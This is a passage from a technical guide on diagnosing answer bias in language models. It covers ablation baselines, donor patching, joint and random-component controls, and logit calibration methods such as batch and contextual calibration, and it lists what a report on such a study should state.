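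| Far from the sum of the other two | Any | Any | Later layers or the normalisation respond to the intervention | Hold the scale fixed and measure the direct effect |
| Nil | Nil | Nil | No part in the bias, a backup that compensates, or an intervention that did not run | Read the output back, then test components jointly |

The interpretation is less certain when only two of the three results are available. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation lowered performance by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, with standard deviations of about 6 across samples of the questions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing the part of the heads' output that varies between problems. But the heads could also have large offsets that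 favour particular digits, and accuracy would show these only if they changed which questions the model got right.

The yes-rate should be reported beside this table rather than in it, because a component may push scores toward one answer without changing any answers on easy questions. Testing harder questions, whose scores are nearer zero, would show whether the push changes answers.

### Step 4: Patch from donors without the bias

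The tester finds a version of the prompt on which the model doesn't have the bias, copies the candidate component's output from that run into the biased run, and then copies its output from the biased run into the unbiased one. The copied values come from real runs, so they are less likely than zeros to be unlike the inputs later layers normally receive.

LLaDA's answers about "cat" and "dog" suggest a convenient kind of donor, a prompt with the labels in a different order. The prompt with runs of up to three identical labels gave a nearly even split, and it has the same review to classify, label words and number of examples as the biased prompt, where the labels alternate. Patching between the two would show which components carry the effect of label order.

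An even split can also come from guessing, so it helps to check that the model answers the donor prompts accurately. Patching the whole final residual stream at the answer position once is also a useful check, because it must reproduce the donor's answer exactly. If it doesn't, the code has probably misaligned the positions.

Donor prompts often differ in more than the bias, which can be misleading. In the audit, Alam scored the heads on how strongly they distinguished unfair replies from fair ones and, separately, long replies from short ones. In Qwen, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950. This and several other correlations suggested that the method had found heads that respond to length.

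Alam then asked the model the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief replies, length explained only 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores. Across all four prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64%, more than length and fairness combined. For answer bias, the equivalent test is to patch from a second donor that has the same change in wording or length but keeps the bias. If this lowers d just as much, the component is responding to the wording or the length.

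### Step 5: Test the candidates jointly

Some contributions appear only when several components change together. Suppose K adds 2 to d, and a backup replaces 70% of that when K is removed. Removing K alone then lowers d by only 0.6, and removing the backup alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers d by 2. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects is a sign of such a backup.

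The test should also include components that push against the bias. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently make a model worse at its task. A proposed circuit that leaves out all the harmful components and half of the helpful ones can appear to explain all of the model's performance. The same can happen with answer bias. Suppose one component adds 4 towards "yes", another removes 2, and the total is 2. A group of other components that also happen to add up to 2 would seem to explain all of the bias.

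To guard against this, list the offsets of all the components and the learned output biases, and check that they add up to the average d from Step 1. Then remove the candidates' offsets together, and repeat the test, leaving a different candidate out of the removal each time. If leaving a candidate out doesn't change the result, there is little reason to include it in the group.

### Step 6: Check for general damage

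A broken model may answer "yes" less often because it no longer answers the question. Alam found this when zeroing one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The method's original description was ambiguous, so Alam selected heads under two readings of it, and one of the resulting sets seemed to reduce unfairness by 12.7 percentage points. But 31% of the replies were unclassifiable. The published rates imply these counts for the 80 questions:

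| Llama-3.1-8B | Unfair | Fair | Unclassifiable | Unfair share of classified replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 51 | 21 | 8 | 70.8% |
| Selected heads zeroed | 32 | 23 | 25 | 58.2% |

There were 19 fewer unfair replies but only two more fair ones, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from replies that no longer fitted either category. Alam had set a 20% limit on unclassifiable replies and therefore excluded this result. Counting unclassifiable replies as not unfair would have exaggerated the improvement, making the unfairness rate appear to fall from 64% to 40%.

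Leaving unclassifiable replies out of the rate doesn't completely solve the problem, because garbled text can still fit a category. On an earlier set of 100 questions, zeroing a random set of heads in Qwen seemed to turn 19 unfair replies into fair ones. Fourteen of those 19 replies contained faults such as doubled words, compared with 20 of the other 81.

A test of answer bias should separate the cases where the correct answer is "yes" from those where it is "no", and report how many of each the model gets right, gets wrong, or answers in some other way. Removing a push towards "yes" should raise accuracy on the "no" cases, perhaps with a small drop on the "yes" cases. If accuracy falls on both, the intervention has destroyed evidence the model was using. One-word answers can't show whether the model still writes normally, so researchers should also measure its perplexity on ordinary text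 and read some longer replies.

### Step 7: Compare with random components and a known effect

Removing almost anything from a network can change its answers. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the 1% of units most closely linked to a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. The general effect of ablating units could therefore explain most of the first drop.

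For a fair comparison, draw random components of the same type and number from the same layers, and apply the same baseline to them. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) did this for heads in a model that matches images with text, and repeated the draw ten times. Alam also made ten draws for each model, replacing every selected head with another from its layer. After excluding draws with too many unclassifiable replies, the unfairness rates were:

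| Model | Intact | Range with random heads zeroed | Usable draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.2% | 64.1–100% | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 60.3–88.6% | 8 |

Some random sets made Qwen decline to choose much more often, and others almost stopped it from declining. Comparing the selected heads with only one random set could have made the heads look either powerful or useless.

Even with ten draws, a candidate that is no different from the random components has a one in eleven chance of showing the largest effect. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 draws. The spread of effects across draws also depends on what is measured. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell by only 0.53%. The yes-rate could still have changed, because extra errors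 on one answer can offset corrections on the other.

A random head from the same layer may write a much shorter vector than the candidate, so zeroing it would disturb the normalisation less. Subtracting a vector in a random direction, with the same length as the candidate's offset, would control for this.

It also helps to test whether the bias depends on these components in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating circuits for five other tasks. For circuits made up of heads and MLP layers, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating the others, depending on the method used to select the components. A study of answer bias could also ablate components that matter for an unrelated task. If the yes-rate falls as far as it does when the candidate is ablated,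 the fall is little evidence that the bias depends on the candidate in particular.

Finally, a null result needs a positive control, an intervention that should have an effect. Alam used the heads that scored highly for fair replies but not for unfair ones. Zeroing them turned 8 fair replies into unfair ones in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and none the other way, so the experiment could detect an effect of that size. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the overall rate stayed within the range for random heads.

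For answer bias, a researcher can check the procedure against a known effect by adding a constant vector to one component's output on every input, sized to raise d by 2, and running the procedure again. Offset removal and zero ablation should each lower d by 2 more than before, while mean ablation, with the average recalculated, should change d by the same amount as before. Any other outcome points to a reaction in later layers or a fault in the code.

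### Correcting the logits instead

A researcher who only wants fairer answers may not need to change the model's internals. Calibration methods subtract a constant from the final yes-minus-no logit difference, and they differ in how they choose that constant. Contextual calibration uses the model's preference on inputs without content. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the average score over a batch of real test inputs and doesn't require their right answers. Bhatt and Ivanova use the average over a separate set of about 100 questions, half with the right answer yes and half no.

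These corrections can work very well. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B got 59.0% of the yes/no questions right on bAbI, a reading comprehension test. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction raised its accuracy by 28.9 points and reduced its bias from 0.410 to 0.009. On COMPS, which asks about the properties of animals and objects, the correction left the instruction-tuned version's accuracy at 86.3% because that model already had little bias.

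Inputs without content can give a poor estimate of the constant. Zhou, Wan and colleagues describe a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model tends to predict a match, so the correction lowers that answer's score on real inputs too. On this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.20% to 56.86%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.45%.

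Guo and Yuan compared the corrections on label collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same label whatever the query. They tested 86 combinations of model and label words using eight worked examples, and 45 collapsed. They read the answers from the logits in a single pass.

| Correction | Collapsed conditions rebalanced |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Subtracting the score on the same query without examples | 4 of 45 |
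| Subtracting the average over the test batch | 45 of 45, with accuracy restored in 36 |

Contextual calibration worked best when the preference on empty inputs was nearly as large as the preference on real queries. Among the 38 most severe cases, it succeeded in four of the five where the empty-input preference was at least 80% of the real-query preference, and in none where it was below 55%. The rest of the bias must have come from the examples or the query, which a constant estimated on empty inputs can't account for. In a larger test with four labels, contextual calibration repaired only 49 of 894 collapsed conditions, while batch calibration repaired 824.

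Rebalanced answers alone don't show that a bias is the same for every query, though Guo and Yuan take their 45 successes as a sign of this. They counted a condition as rebalanced if the model gave each label at least about 20% of the time. Subtracting the average centres the scores on zero, so unless they are very lopsided, a good share will fall on each side, even if they are pure noise. The 36 conditions with restored accuracy are stronger evidence, because they show that the model had still ranked the queries well and that a constant had hidden the ranking. In the other nine, the centred scores contained no information about the query, so the answers became more varied but not reliable.

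### Why a successful correction does not locate the cause

In the four-input example, subtracting the average d of 2 corrects every answer, whether the constant comes from K, from another head, or from a hundred components that contribute 0.02 each. The correction uses only d, which is the same in all these models.

Guo and Yuan describe batch calibration as a probe of where the bias lies, but it can show only that a constant in the final scores accounts for much of the bias. Their other measurements narrow the possibilities only a little. Across their wider tests, 45 combinations of model and label words collapsed, and in 33 of these the model already leaned towards the same label without any examples. This suggests that many of the biases start as a preference for one label word, which the examples then strengthen or fail to overcome.

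The constant also changes with the conditions. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated on one dataset to another, and only 22% of the transfers kept at least 80% of the original benefit. For transfers between models and between prompt formats, only 10% did. A researcher should therefore expect offsets inside the model to change with the prompt too, and should not treat one measurement of K as a fixed property.

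Batch calibration also assumes that the right answers are balanced. If a share p of the batch has the true answer "yes", the average that it subtracts is

p × (average d on true "yes" cases) + (1 − p) × (average d on true "no" cases)

With K removed, the four-input model has no bias and answers everything correctly. It scores 2.5 and 1.5 on the true "yes" cases and −1.5 and −2.5 on the others. If 90% of the batch are true "yes" cases, and each group is split evenly between its two scores, the average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. This average is positive only because most of the cases are true "yes" cases. Subtracting it as if it were bias turns every score of 1.5 into −0.1, so half of the "yes" cases become wrong and accuracy falls from 100% to 55%.

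Bhatt and Ivanova's balanced calibration set avoids this error, but it needs some labelled questions. Even with a balanced set, a model may be more confident about one answer than the other. Suppose its scores are 9 and 1 on two true "yes" cases and −1 on each of two true "no" cases. All four answers are right, but subtracting the average of 2 turns the second "yes" into a "no". Researchers can also use the labelled questions to choose how much of the average to subtract. Zhou, Wan and colleagues raised average accuracy on 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3% this way.

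### Choosing between the output and the inside

A correction at the output keeps all of the model's evidence, doesn't disturb later layers and needs only the logits. An internal edit can affect other tasks and do the kind of damage that Alam found.

But a constant at the output can't repair a bias that varies with the question. It is also hard to apply to free text, where the answer may come after many other words. Guo and Yuan added the contextual correction to the label logits at each pass of their three diffusion models. This cleanly repaired only four of the 96 conditions, although not all 96 had collapsed beforehand. An internal edit can also do better than a constant, as UniBias did in Llama-2 on questions sorted by answer type.

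The output correction is therefore a useful comparison for an internal edit. If removing K's offset lowers the average d by 2, the matching correction subtracts 2 from the intact model's d on every input, and we can compare the two sets of answers one by one. If they match, the edit has only moved the threshold, and the simpler correction would have the same effect. If the edit gives better answers than the correction, it must also have changed something that depends on the input. If it gives worse ones, it has probably removed something useful or disrupted later layers.

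### What to report

Missing details in a method's description can change which components researchers blame for bias. Alam's two readings of the social-bias method selected two sets of ten heads in Qwen that shared only two heads. Zeroing one set did almost nothing, while zeroing the other turned eight fair replies into unfair ones and no unfair replies into fair ones. The original description also didn't say how many top-ranked heads to consider, so another group could follow it faithfully and test different heads.

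A report on answer bias needs at least the following details.

| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Component | The layer and head, MLP layer or value vector, and the token positions of the intervention |
| Baseline | The exact replacement value, or the vector subtracted and the share of it removed |
| Reference set | The number and source of the inputs, their right answers, labels and option orders, and how the average treats token positions |
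| Donor rule | What each donor shares with the input, what differs, how often the model answers "yes" on the donors, and the direction of the swap |
| Measure | The yes-minus-no logit difference for each true answer, the yes-rate, and how the study counts unclassifiable answers |
| Learned biases | Whether the software folded value biases into the layer's output bias, and whether the intervention changed that output bias |
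| Controls | The number of random draws, how they match the candidate, and the full range of results |

The entry on learned biases applies to the audit. Alam notes that the output projections in these models have no bias, so zeroing a head removes exactly what that head writes. But Qwen-2.5 has value biases, so zeroing the same head after folding them would remove something different.

With these details, a result for K might read: "In the original weights, we subtracted K's average output at the final position over 400 balanced questions. This lowered the yes-minus-no logit difference by 2.0, whether the true answer was yes or no, and reduced the yes-rate from 75% to 50%. Mean ablation over the same questions changed neither." Another researcher could repeat that test and would know that a different result after folding the biases does not necessarily contradict it.
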